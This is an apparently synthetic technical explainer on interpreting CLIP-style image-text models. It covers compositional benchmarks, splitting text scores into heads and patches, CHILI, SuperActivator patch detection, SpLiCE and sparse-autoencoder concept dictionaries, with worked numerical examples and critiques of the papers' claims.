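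| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 71.3 | 22.2 | 61.3 | 39.2 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 63.1 | 20.2 | 61.8 | 41.5 |
| NegCLIP | 79.2 | 21.8 | 72.4 | 31.4 |
| SigLIP | 53.6 | 13.3 | 48.4 | 26.3 |
| DCSM, trained on COCO | 95.7 | 39.9 | 68.1 | 48.6 |

NegCLIP's training adds harder negatives, which are captions with shuffled nouns and adjectives, so the loss penalises a model that ignores which word goes with which. NegCLIP scored 8 points higher than CLIP's ViT-B/32 on fruit and 11 points higher on attributes in photographs, but no higher on coloured shapes and 8 points lower on negation. The benefit seems greatest where the test resembles the altered captions. *Not Just What's There* warns that this kind of fine-tuning overwrites what CLIP learned before and can make it generalise less well.

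SigLIP's newer loss did not help with any of these errors, and the model scored below both CLIP models in every column. The comparison does not include SigLIP 2, which adds caption writing to its training. OFA's results on the lemon test are a reason to check whether captioning reduces the bias.

Richer captions address the cause that Schrodi and colleagues identified, and their experiments suggest that captions mentioning more attributes would weaken the bias towards objects. Alhamoud and colleagues' rewritten captions raised accuracy in the multiple-choice negation test, but it stayed below 60% even with multiple-choice training. Neither result shows that richer captions would stop a cat's face from scoring high for "tail".

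DCSM did best on everything except attributes in photographs, where NegCLIP had the advantage of training on similar swaps. DCSM's accuracy on coloured shapes was still only 40%. It can also be less accurate in ordinary classification, which matters for concept bottleneck models. On Flowers102, a set of flower species, accuracy fell from 67.7% to 43.7%, although Kang and colleagues describe the loss in ordinary classification as minimal.

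## Where in the image encoder the evidence for a concept lies

DCSM replaces the text score with one that a network has to learn. The ordinary text score can be divided among the parts of the picture without any training. If a photograph of a bird scores 0.24 for "striped belly", a calculation inside the image encoder shows how much of the 0.24 came through patches on the belly and how much through patches on the branch behind the bird.

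### Splitting a text score into heads and patches

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) derives this calculation for CLIP models whose image encoder is a vision transformer. This kind of encoder has patch tokens and an extra vector called the class token, which starts out the same for every image. In each layer, an attention block updates the tokens by moving information between them, and then a small network called an MLP updates each token separately.

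Both steps add their output to a token's current vector instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the class token therefore equals its starting vector $z_0$ plus everything that the layers have added. A matrix $P$ projects this sum into the shared space and gives the image embedding:

$$x = P z_0 + \sum_{l} P a_l + \sum_{l} P m_l$$

Here $a_l$ is what the attention block of layer $l$ adds to the class token, and $m_l$ is what the MLP adds. The attention term splits further, because each block consists of several heads that work in parallel. Head $h$ gives every token $i$ an attention weight $\alpha_i^{l,h}$, and the weights add up to 1. It then multiplies each token's vector $z_i$ by a matrix $W^{l,h}$ and adds up the weighted results. The contribution of one patch through one head is

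$$c_{i,l,h} = \alpha_i^{l,h}\, P\, W^{l,h} z_i$$

Taking the dot product of everything with the text embedding $y$ gives

$$x\cdot y = \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h}\cdot y + \varepsilon$$

where the remainder $\varepsilon$ comes from the starting vector and the MLPs.

In an invented case with two heads and two patches, the first head gives the belly patch an attention weight of 0.3. The vector it reads there, after both matrices, has a dot product of 0.3 with "striped belly", so this term is 0.09. The other terms work the same way:

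| | Belly patch | Branch patch | Total for the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture head | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Location head | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| **Total for the patch** | 0.11 | 0.07 | **0.18** |

With a remainder of 0.06, the text score is 0.24. The row totals show which heads produced the score, and the column totals form a heatmap when laid out over the picture.

Real encoders also normalise the class token before the projection by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Gandelsman and colleagues record these two numbers for each image and treat them as constants, which keeps the sum exact. Scaling the embedding to length one then divides every term by the same number.

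### Labelling heads with text

Most of these terms have little effect on ImageNet accuracy. To measure a component's importance, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced its contribution with the average over ImageNet's validation images, so that it no longer varied between images. Replacing the contributions of all the MLPs in an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 model lowered accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Replacing those of all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but accuracy fell sharply when those four were replaced too.

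These experiments measure only direct contributions to the final sum. An early layer might detect stripes and write that information into the patch tokens, where a late head uses it. Replacing the early layer's term in the sum with its average doesn't affect this indirect contribution, so the experiments can underestimate how much a layer matters, even when it is essential.

The last four layers of ViT-L/14 contain 64 heads. Each head's contribution lies in the shared space, so one can compare it with text. An algorithm called TextSpan labels a head as follows:

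1. It collects the head's contributions for many images.
2. From a pool of 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT, it chooses the one whose dot product with these contributions varies most from image to image.
3. It subtracts that direction from the contributions and from the remaining descriptions, then repeats the search.

Some heads turn out to have a clear theme, and others do not:

| Head | Among the first descriptions chosen | Theme |
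|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" | Shape |
| Layer 22, head 11 | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" | Colour |
| Layer 21, head 11 | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" | Location |
| Layer 22, head 9 | "A photo of food", "delicate soap bubble play" | Unclear |

As a check, Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each head's output that lies along its chosen descriptions and replaced the rest with its average. With 60 descriptions per head, accuracy was still 72.8%. This is limited evidence for the descriptions, because a head in this model can vary along only about 64 directions, and almost any 60 different descriptions would cover nearly all of them. Better evidence is that ChatGPT's descriptions preserved more accuracy than common English words or random directions, even with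 only ten per head.

Removing a head tests whether CLIP uses what that head encodes. The Waterbirds dataset pastes birds from CUB onto land or water backgrounds, and models often mistake a land bird for a water bird when there is water behind it. The researchers removed the heads whose descriptions concerned location by replacing their contributions with averages. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background.

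| | All heads | Location heads removed | Ten random heads removed (best of five tries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | 72.9 | 57.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | 43.3 | 37.0 |

For ViT-L/14, accuracy on land birds over water rose by 25 points, while accuracy on water birds over water fell by only one. CLIP evidently relied on the location heads to classify these birds. But the best of five random removals also gained ten points on this model, so part of the improvement may have little to do with location. In ViT-H/14, the worst group gained six points, but accuracy on water birds over water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%.

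### Why a heatmap can mislead

A heatmap of patch contributions often outlines an object well. Gandelsman and colleagues computed heatmaps for the class names of 4,276 ImageNet images and marked the patches above a threshold. They compared the marked patches with hand-drawn outlines using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. The mean IoU was 54.5%, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method.

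But every image in that test contains the object named in the text. A heatmap for an absent concept also has brightest patches, and they can look just as convincing if the program stretches the colours to fill the scale. The researchers subtracted the average heatmap over all class names, which removes whatever a patch contributes to every phrase. Of the four parts of a text score, this removes the constant and the image offset but keeps the concept offset. Even after the subtraction, a bright patch doesn't necessarily mean the concept is present.

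The evidence in a bright patch may also have come from elsewhere in the image. Before the last four of ViT-L/14's 24 layers, the tokens have exchanged information 20 times. A patch token on the branch may therefore contain information about the bird, which the calculation attributes to the branch.

Vision transformers tend to develop a few *high-norm tokens*, whose vectors are unusually long. According to *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, these tokens store information about the whole image, so their positions on the heatmap are a poor guide to where a concept appears. A token's contribution grows with the length of the vector that a head reads, so one high-norm token on an empty patch of sky can appear brighter on the heatmap than the bird.

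Finally, some heads respond to the setting. A location head may add to the score for "webbed feet" when it detects water, since ducks and water often appear together in captions. The heatmap then correctly shows that the water raised the score, but a user who assumes it shows where the feet are will be misled.

### CHILI: separating the object from its context

Kazmierczak and colleagues designed CHILI to remove the last two sources of error without retraining CLIP. CHILI starts with the map $A_{l,h}$ of one head's patch contributions to a text score. A median filter replaces each value with the median of the three-by-three block around it. If one patch contributes 0.20 and its eight neighbours contribute 0.01 each, the filter changes the 0.20 to 0.01, and the method sets aside the other 0.19 as coming from a high-norm token.

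CHILI then gives each head a weight according to how well its filtered maps match outlines drawn by people:

$$w_{l,h} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,1 - e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{IoU}}\,\right]$$

The average runs over training images, each paired with the outline of one concept it contains. The IoU compares this outline with the patches where the filtered map is above its mean, and $\alpha$ is an adjustable constant. With $\alpha = 4$, a head with an IoU of 0.40 on every image would get a weight of 0.8, and one with an IoU of 0.056 on every image would get 0.2.

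Multiplying the filtered map by $w_{l,h}$ gives the head's object part, and multiplying it by $1 - w_{l,h}$ gives its context part. Suppose the texture head in the earlier example has a weight of 0.8, the location head has a weight of 0.2, and the filter changes nothing. The object part of the score is then 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.096, and the context part is 0.084. A concept bottleneck model uses only the object part as its concept score.

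Despite its name, the object part includes contributions from outside the object. In the example, the branch patch supplies 0.02 of the 0.096. Each head has one weight for all patches and all concepts, so CHILI changes how much a head counts without restricting which patches it draws on. The weights also come only from images that contain the concept, so they don't reflect what a head does when the concept is missing.

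CHILI improved the outlines slightly over the unfiltered sum of all heads. The mean IoU rose from 57.1% to 60.2% for whole objects in ImageNet and from 46.2% to 47.7% for parts of objects. The next table shows how well the scores separate photographs that show a part from photographs of the same class that do not, and how accurately a concept bottleneck model classifies images using each score. MonumAI is a collection of photographs of monuments in different architectural styles.

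| | AUC, full score | AUC, CHILI | Class accuracy, full score | Class accuracy, CHILI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 0.550 | 0.587 | 74.7% | 74.3% |
| ImageNet | 0.495 | 0.596 | 73.6% | 72.8% |
| CUB | 0.485 | 0.533 | 65.1% | 64.9% |

Accuracy drops by less than one percentage point on every dataset, but the benefit is also modest. Even on ImageNet, the photograph with the part gets the higher score only 60% of the time, and on CUB the result is close to chance. What the filter set aside had almost the same AUC as the full score on all three datasets, which fits the view that high-norm tokens hold general information about the image.

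Kazmierczak and colleagues interpret the tiny loss on CUB as a sign that evidence from the object dominates there. A less favourable explanation is that the object part of the score identifies the species almost as well as the full score does, so the model can still predict a belly pattern from the species. An AUC of 0.533 suggests that this explanation is at least partly right. The researchers acknowledge that they did not fully separate object from context, and that they assumed each head plays a single role, which the mixed labels from TextSpan make doubtful.

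### A few patches carry the clearest signal

Goldberg and colleagues looked for the evidence in the patch tokens instead of tracing contributions to the class token. They scored every patch token by its dot product with a learned concept vector. They used datasets in which people had outlined each object or material, so they could compare the scores of patches on the concept with those of patches from images without it.

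Most patches on a concept scored within the range that covers nearly all patches from images without it. In Llama-3.2-Vision, on OpenSurfaces, a dataset of surface materials, at most about 40% of the patches on a material scored above the 98th percentile of patches from images without that material. A few patches scored far higher, and Goldberg and colleagues call these *SuperActivators*. Most images that showed a material had at least one patch above the 98th percentile.

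That percentile would still make a poor threshold for detection. By definition, 2% of patches from images without the material exceed it, which is about five patches in an image with 256. The detection rule therefore uses a separate threshold for each concept. It reports concept $c$ as present if

$$\max_i\; z_i\cdot v_c \;\ge\; \tau_c$$

where $z_i$ is the vector of patch $i$ and $v_c$ the concept vector. The researchers chose each threshold $\tau_c$ to give the highest F1 on a set of labelled validation images. For most concepts in Llama, detection worked best when only the top 5–10% of patches on the concept exceeded the threshold. Lowering it caught more of the object but let in too many patches from other images.

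One photograph shows a dog reflected in a car's wing mirror. The scores for "animal" and "person" are both raised in the same region, so a heatmap for "person" could easily convince a user that the photograph shows a person. However, only "animal" has patches that score above the threshold.

On COCO, this rule reached an F1 of 0.83 with Llama, compared with 0.67 for averaged tokens and 0.57 for the class token. These are the corresponding results for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, again with vectors learned from labelled examples:

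| | COCO | OpenSurfaces | Pascal | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random patch | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Average over patches | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Class token | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Highest-scoring patch | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

The highest patch beat the class token by 6 to 9 points on the three sets of real photographs. It had no advantage on this version of CLEVR, where each computer-generated image shows a single object. The gain does not depend on fitting the vectors to labels. With vectors obtained by grouping similar embeddings, and labels used only to match groups with concepts, the highest patch reached 0.70 on COCO and the class token 0.58.

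CHILI's median filter removes an isolated peak as an artefact, while the SuperActivator rule takes it as the best evidence available. Either can be right in some cases, since the peak may come from a high-norm token or from a small part of the object, such as a bird's eye that fills a single patch. The filter will tend to erase such small parts along with the artefacts. The SuperActivator rule accepts a peak anywhere in the image, so a correct detection does not prove that the patch with the peak lies on the object.

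### Why the gaps between patches widen

The revised version of the SuperActivator paper includes a theorem about how such peaks could grow. It considers a single attention head that is aligned with a concept in two ways. A patch with a positive score attends most to other patches with high scores, with strength $\gamma$, and the head adds what it reads back along the same concept direction, with strength $\lambda$. If $s_i$ is the score of patch $i$, one layer changes it to

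$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda\sum_j \alpha_{ij}s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}}$$

Goldberg and colleagues prove that the gap $\Delta = s_a - s_b$ between any two patches with different scores then grows to

$$\Delta' = \left(1 + \lambda\gamma\,\overline{V}\right)\Delta$$

$\overline{V}$ measures how much the scores vary among the patches that receive attention, and it is always positive. A patch with a higher score attends more to other high-scoring patches, so it gains more than a patch with a lower score.

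Suppose eight patches score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2, with $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ both 0.5. After one layer, the scores are 0.15, 1.29 and 2.48. Both gaps started at 1, and the lower one is now 1.14 and the upper one 1.20. The upper gap grows faster because the scores are skewed, with many low values and a few high ones. A second theorem states this condition exactly. If the same head is applied repeatedly, attention eventually concentrates on the most extreme patches. All high-scoring patches then receive nearly the same addition, and the gaps between their scores shrink relative to the scores themselves, so the peaks stand out only for a limited number of layers.

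The theorem assumes that the head reads and writes only the concept, and that no other part of the network changes the scores. If there is limited interference, a gap between scores is guaranteed to grow only if it is large relative to the full range of scores. The theorem also does not explain where the initial differences come from. In the idealised case, the order of the patches never changes, so a patch of bark that starts with the highest score for "striped belly" keeps the highest score, and its margin grows. The evidence that peaks tend to be correct comes only from the comparison with human labels.

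Real models contain heads of roughly this type. The researchers found at least one for every concept in every model they tested, with a median of six. They removed heads in order of alignment and measured the gap between the top 5% of tokens and typical ones. In 80 of 83 concept-model pairs, this shrank the gap more than removing heads in random order. The three exceptions, all in CLIP, were the related concepts "appliance", "electronic" and "TV".

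### What the final embedding loses

The decomposition suggests why the class token misses concepts that are detectable in a single patch. Each head's attention weights add up to 1 and don't depend on the phrase being tested. If a head spread its attention evenly over 256 patches, a striped belly that filled two of them would get less than 1% of the weight. Heads can concentrate on part of the picture, but CLIP's training favors attention to what captions usually mention. The maximum over patches is taken separately for each phrase, so it can select one patch for "striped belly" and another for "beak" in the same photograph.

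Text scores, and every concept bottleneck model built on them, use only the final embedding. The class-token results above are probably better than such models would achieve, because the researchers gave the class token a learned vector for each concept and chose the best layer for it. Even with these advantages, the class token reached an F1 of 0.70 on COCO, while the highest patch reached 0.79. The gap was larger in Llama, at 26 points. CLIP's loss function trains the class token directly to represent the whole image, which may explain its smaller gap.

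CLIP's training compares only the class token's output with text, so it doesn't directly train a patch token to match the words for what the patch shows. A designer therefore cannot simply replace the class token with patch tokens and keep using the same text phrases. The patch results rely on vectors from example images and on labelled images to set the thresholds.

They also come from an easier test than the one used for CHILI. Pascal's concepts include small parts such as "beak", "ear" and "tail", but most images without a tail presumably show no animal at all, so a method could often tell whether a tail is present just by recognising an animal. An F1 of 0.82 on Pascal and an AUC of 0.53 on CUB are therefore not comparable. Researchers would have to apply the rule to images of birds of the same species, with the belly in view and out of view, to find out whether the highest patch detects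 a striped belly or only a species that usually has one.

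## Splitting an embedding into a few active concepts

A text score measures one concept at a time, so related phrases tend to score high together, as "tail", "hair" and "muzzle" do on photographs of cats. Another approach is to look for a short list of concepts that together reproduce the whole embedding. The list then includes "tail" only if it accounts for part of the embedding that "cat" and "hair" don't.

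### SpLiCE: an image as a sum of words

In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024), the concepts are the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs. The vocabulary excludes near-duplicates, such as a phrase whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another entry's.

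Because of the modality gap, positive amounts of text embeddings cannot add up to an image embedding. SpLiCE therefore mean-centres the image embedding and the word embeddings, then scales the results to length one. Let $z$ be the centred image embedding, $C$ a matrix with one column per word, and $w$ the list of weights. SpLiCE looks for

$$\min_{w\,\ge\,0}\ \|w\|_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \cos(z,\,Cw)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon$$

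where $\|w\|_0$ is the number of non-zero weights. The solution is the shortest list of words whose weighted sum points in almost the same direction as the image. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the program solves an easier problem instead, which *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) gives as

$$\min_{w}\ \|z-Cw\|^2+\lambda\|w\|_1$$

with the weights again limited to zero or above. The term $\|w\|_1$ adds up the sizes of the weights. Penalising it pushes most of them to exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list.

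Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, with the embeddings "sparrow" (1, 0, 0), "bird" (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "branch" (0, 0, 1). A photograph of a sparrow on a branch has the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6).

| | Separate score | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 0.4 | Weight, λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sparrow" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| "bird" | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "branch" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
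| **Cosine between sum and photograph** | – | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.80 |

"Bird" ranks above "branch" when each concept is scored separately, but it gets no weight in the sum because "sparrow" already covers everything "bird" would contribute. The strongest penalty also removes "branch", which shortens the list but worsens the match.

A concept can have a weight of zero and still be present in the image. In this photograph of a sparrow, "bird" has a weight of 0 because "sparrow" is also in the vocabulary. If the designer deleted "sparrow", the weight of "bird" would rise to 0.64. The weights summarize an image well, but they are a poor test of whether a concept is present when it overlaps with others in the vocabulary.

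Bhalla and colleagues exclude negative weights because most concepts have no meaningful opposite. For example, an embedding of (0, 1, 0) equals 1.67 times "bird" minus 1.33 times "sparrow", which is exact but hard to interpret. Without negative weights, the best approximation is 0.6 times "bird", whose cosine similarity with the embedding is only 0.6.

Bhalla and colleagues recommend 10 to 30 words per image, partly because earlier research found that people understand explanations best with fewer than 32 concepts. The sums of words classify images almost as accurately as CLIP's own embeddings, yet their cosine similarity with those embeddings is low. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that SpLiCE keeps the meaning and loses only other information. But classification tests only the information needed to tell the classes apart. A sum could lose the stripes on a bird's belly without affecting accuracy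 on a dataset where "bird" is a single class. That would fit SpLiCE's poor results on CUB's 200 bird species in Ozdemir and colleagues' comparison.

The method also assumes that an embedding is roughly the sum of its concepts. To check this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and tried to rebuild the combined image's embedding as a weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings. The best weights were close to one half each, and the result had a cosine of about 0.76 with the true embedding. Unrelated images would also do fairly well on this test because all CLIP image embeddings share a large common component. If each pair of images had the average cosine of 0.47 that Liang and colleagues measured, the best combination of two unrelated images would reach about 0.55 with a third. The sum is therefore a better approximation than unrelated images would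 give, but still a rough one. The test also covers only separate pictures, not attributes of one object.

SpLiCE may be most useful for describing whole image collections, where errors on individual ones matter less. In CIFAR-100, for example, it revealed that the concepts "woman" and "swimwear" are correlated, because many photographs of women show them in swimwear.

### Learning the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder

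SpLiCE can describe an image only with the words in its vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own dictionary of directions from a large set of embeddings, without any labels. It processes an embedding $x$ in two stages:

$$z=\phi\big(W(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat{x}=b+\sum_j z_j\,d_j$$

1. The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b$ and multiplies by a learned matrix $W$. This gives one number per latent, and there are usually many more latents than entries in the embedding, such as 4,096 for an embedding of 512 numbers.
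2. A sparsity rule $\phi$ sets most of these numbers to zero. The remaining ones are the activations $z_j$.
3. The decoder multiplies each activation by that latent's dictionary direction $d_j$ and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original embedding.

Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and the directions to minimise a loss such as

$$L=\|\hat{x}-x\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the embedding, and the second penalises the use of many latents. A typical SAE doesn't require solving a new optimisation problem for each image, as SpLiCE does.

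SAEs differ mainly in their sparsity rule. Suppose the encoder gives four latents the values 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. ReLU removes only the negative value. During training, a penalty in the loss pushes the others toward zero, but it also shrinks the useful activations. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, and if all four thresholds are 0.2, it keeps 0.9 and 0.3 at full size and sets the rest to zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each image. BatchTopK applies that limit on average across a batch, so some images can use more latents than others. Matching pursuit selects one latent, subtracts its contribution from the embedding, and repeats on the remainder.

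Under TopK, a latent's activation depends on what else is in the picture. A latent for striped bellies might have a value of 0.3 before TopK in two photographs, one with a plain background and one with a busy background. That value might be the 20th highest in the first photograph and the 40th highest in the second. If $k$ is 32, TopK keeps the latent active in the first and sets it to zero in the second, although the evidence for stripes is equally strong in both.

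Sparsity also loses information. Dhimoïla and colleagues trained matching-pursuit SAEs on embeddings from CLIP's ViT-B/32, with 20 active latents per input. The reconstructions explained 84–86% of the variation in the embeddings, but using them in place of the originals lowered ImageNet accuracy from 60% to 35%. The unexplained 14–16% evidently contained much of the information that separates similar classes.

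### Naming the latents

An SAE's latents are numbered, not named. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, found that CLIP's text encoder can often supply the names. They trained an SAE on CLIP embeddings of CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and compared each latent's direction with the text embeddings of the 20,000 most frequent English words. If $y_v$ is the embedding of word $v$, the name of latent $j$ is

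$$\text{name}(j)=\arg\max_{v}\ \cos(d_j,\,y_v)$$

Some of the names fit well even on datasets not used in training. For example, the images with the highest activations for "asleep" showed sleeping animals of several species.

Every latent gets a name this way, however distant the closest word is. Rao and colleagues therefore asked people whether the images that activated a latent most had something in common, and whether the name described it. They compared the answers for latents with high, medium and low cosines to their names. The images were more consistent for the SAE's latents than for individual neurons in CLIP's output, but they were less consistent for latents with lower cosines. A latent with a low cosine may therefore have no simple meaning.

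Since the vocabulary contains only single words, a latent for striped bellies would have to be called something like "striped", "belly" or "sparrow", and each of those names would mislead a user. The study also looked only at the strongest activations, so the name "striped" could fit a latent's top images even if the latent is inactive on many other striped objects.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways this mismatch can arise. In feature splitting, one concept is spread over several latents. In feature absorption, a general latent stays inactive when a more specific latent covers the case, so a "bird" latent might be inactive for owls. In feature composition, concepts that often appear together share one latent. In one of the paper's SAEs, the latent that best matched "sports ball" was most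 active on four tennis scenes, one of which had no visible ball.

A second SAE trained on the same embeddings may also have different latents. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained five SAEs on SigLIP 2 with different random starting values. For each pair of SAEs, they matched the latents as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity between the matched directions. The average was 0.16 over all 4,096 latents, but 0.92 over the 512 with the highest average activation, which accounted for about 99% of all activation.

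Frequent concepts such as "red" are therefore reproducible, but rare ones such as "yaks" often aren't. Striped bellies would probably be a rare concept for an SAE trained on general photographs, so the absence of a latent for them in one dictionary would be only weak evidence that CLIP doesn't encode the concept.

### Bottlenecks made of latents

A concept bottleneck model usually starts with a list of phrases, and its designer may not know whether CLIP can detect them. For their Discover-then-Name model, Rao and colleagues instead train an SAE first, then name its latents, and finally train a linear classifier to predict the class from the latents' activations. A penalty on the classifier's weights keeps its explanations short. In one example, the model predicts "ball pit" from strong activations of "colorful", "spheres" and "fence". They use the same SAE for ImageNet, Places365, CIFAR-10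 and CIFAR-100, and train a separate classifier for each.

This removes one source of error, since every concept in the bottleneck is at least a direction along which CLIP's embeddings vary. But the latents are fixed before they get names, and the classifier uses only their activations, so shuffling the names wouldn't change its accuracy. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a latent called "fence" detects fences. Leakage through the strength of the activations is also still possible.

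Designers also lose control over the vocabulary. If ornithologists need "striped belly" and the SAE has no such latent, the method can't add one.

Bhalla and colleagues also mention a vision-language model with a sparse dictionary built into its architecture. That model has to be trained from scratch, so it can't be used to explain an existing CLIP model.

### Whether images and captions share latents

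Naming by the nearest word assumes that images and text use similar directions for the same concept. One might then expect a latent for surfboards to be active for both photographs of surfboards and captions about them. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this with SAEs trained on images and captions from COCO. They used embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, and calculated a modality score for each latent:

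$$m_j=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_j]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_j]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}[z_j]}$$

A latent active only for images scores 1, one active only for text scores 0, and one equally active for both scores 0.5. In all four models, the scores were concentrated near 0 and 1, and latents used for only one modality accounted for almost all the activation.

Such latents might only encode whether the input is an image or a text. The team tested this by using each latent's direction to classify inputs as images or texts. Many directions did little better than guessing, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, so they must encode something else.

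The sparsity rule can explain why a latent is active only for images or only for texts even though its direction barely distinguishes the two. Suppose that, before the rule applies, surfboards raise a latent's value to 0.40 in photographs and 0.30 in captions. If a value has to exceed 0.35 to be among the largest, the latent is active for the photographs and never for the captions.

Papadimitriou and colleagues propose that pairs of latents connect the two modalities. They measure the connection between latents $i$ and $j$ with a bridge score:

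$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\;(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

The average is over matching image-caption pairs. The bridge score is high if latent $i$ tends to be active for an image when latent $j$ is active for its caption, and if the two latents have similar directions. For example, if the average product of the activations is 0.2 and the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the score is 0.12. One latent for surfboards in photographs can have high bridge scores with several latents for different descriptions of surfing.

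Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that many of these one-modality latents come from the way the SAE was trained. Very different dictionaries can reproduce the same embeddings about equally well, so they add a preference for shared latents. Their starting point is the Iso-Energy Assumption, which holds that a truly shared concept has the same average squared activation in images and in text. They put it into practice with a penalty:

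$$L=L_{\text{SAE}}-\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(z_i^{\text{image}},\,z_i^{\text{text}}\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of image-caption pairs in the batch, and the cosine compares the two lists of activations. If an image of a dog activates one latent and its caption activates another, the cosine is 0. If both activate the same latent and no others, the cosine is 1 and the loss falls by $\beta/n$. The penalty is stricter than the assumption because it compares each image with its own caption, while the assumption concerns averages over a whole dataset.

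The team first tested the penalty on synthetic embeddings with known concepts. In one version, each shared concept had somewhat different directions for images and text, and in the other, the two directions were nearly identical.

| | Distance to true dictionary (lower is better) | Agreement with true activations (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Different directions, standard SAE | 0.197 | 0.83 |
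| Different directions, SAE with penalty | 0.185 | 0.81 |
| Same directions, standard SAE | 0.396 | 0.29 |
| Same directions, SAE with penalty | 0.184 | 0.52 |

When the directions differed, the penalty had almost no effect, which suggests that it doesn't create spurious shared concepts. When the directions were the same, the standard SAE did badly and the penalty helped, although an agreement of 0.52 is still far from full recovery of the true activations.

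They then trained both kinds of SAE on a million image-text pairs from LAION, using embeddings from six models. To see which latents connect images with text, they added up the bridge scores of all latent pairs that include at least one shared latent and compared the total with that of the remaining latent pairs. The first two columns of the table show the ratio of these totals, converted to a percentage. For the other columns, they rebuilt the embeddings from the penalised SAE, with and without its one-modality latents, and measured how often an image or caption was matched to its partner among 256 candidates.

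| | Alignment through shared latents, no penalty | Alignment through shared latents, with penalty | LAION matches, all latents | LAION matches, shared only | COCO matches, all latents | COCO matches, shared only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 25% | 81% | 88.2% | 76.0% | 53.4% | 43.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 61% | 80% | 90.9% | 89.1% | 56.6% | 53.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 80% | 94% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 61.7% | 57.5% |
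| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 90% | 94% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 67.8% | 63.3% |
| SigLIP | 58% | 69% | 90.7% | 90.1% | 63.6% | 58.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 42% | 60% | 30.7% | 31.3% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

In Dhimoïla and colleagues' table, shared latents carry most of the signal that connects images with text in every model once the penalty is in place, but only 60% of it in SigLIP 2. Removing the other latents lowered performance by about five points on COCO on average, and by 12 points on LAION for the smaller CLIP model. The paper concludes that shared latents carry the entire signal and that removing the others does no harm, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

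The evidence that one-modality latents explain the modality gap is stronger. Within each modality, the most heavily used ones point in almost the same direction, with an average cosine above 0.9, and no two are ever active together, so they act much like a fixed offset that marks an input as an image or a text. The team tried to tell texts from images by their distance to nearby images. Removing all one-modality latents from CLIP's embeddings lowered accuracy from 100% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%, while mean-centring lowered it only to 99%. For matching images with captions, however, centring did slightly better than removal on both LAION and COCO, so someone who only needs concept scores has little reason to prefer the more complicated method.

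The penalty could account for part of this result. The bridge scores depend on which latents an image and its caption activate, and the penalty directly rewards activating the same ones, so we would expect training to increase the first measure. With $\beta$ above about 0.001, the SAE satisfied the penalty with latents that were active for every input and carried no information. The researchers used a value of about 0.0001, at which they saw no such latents.

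But the penalty can't fully explain this, because even without it, shared latents accounted for more than half of the alignment in four of the six models. In another test on CLIP, with a larger dictionary and 50 active latents, an ordinary BatchTopK SAE reached 73%, the same as the penalised SAE. Dhimoïla and colleagues count a latent as shared if between 5% and 95% of its squared activation comes from images, so one with 90% still qualifies, but they report that other thresholds make little difference.

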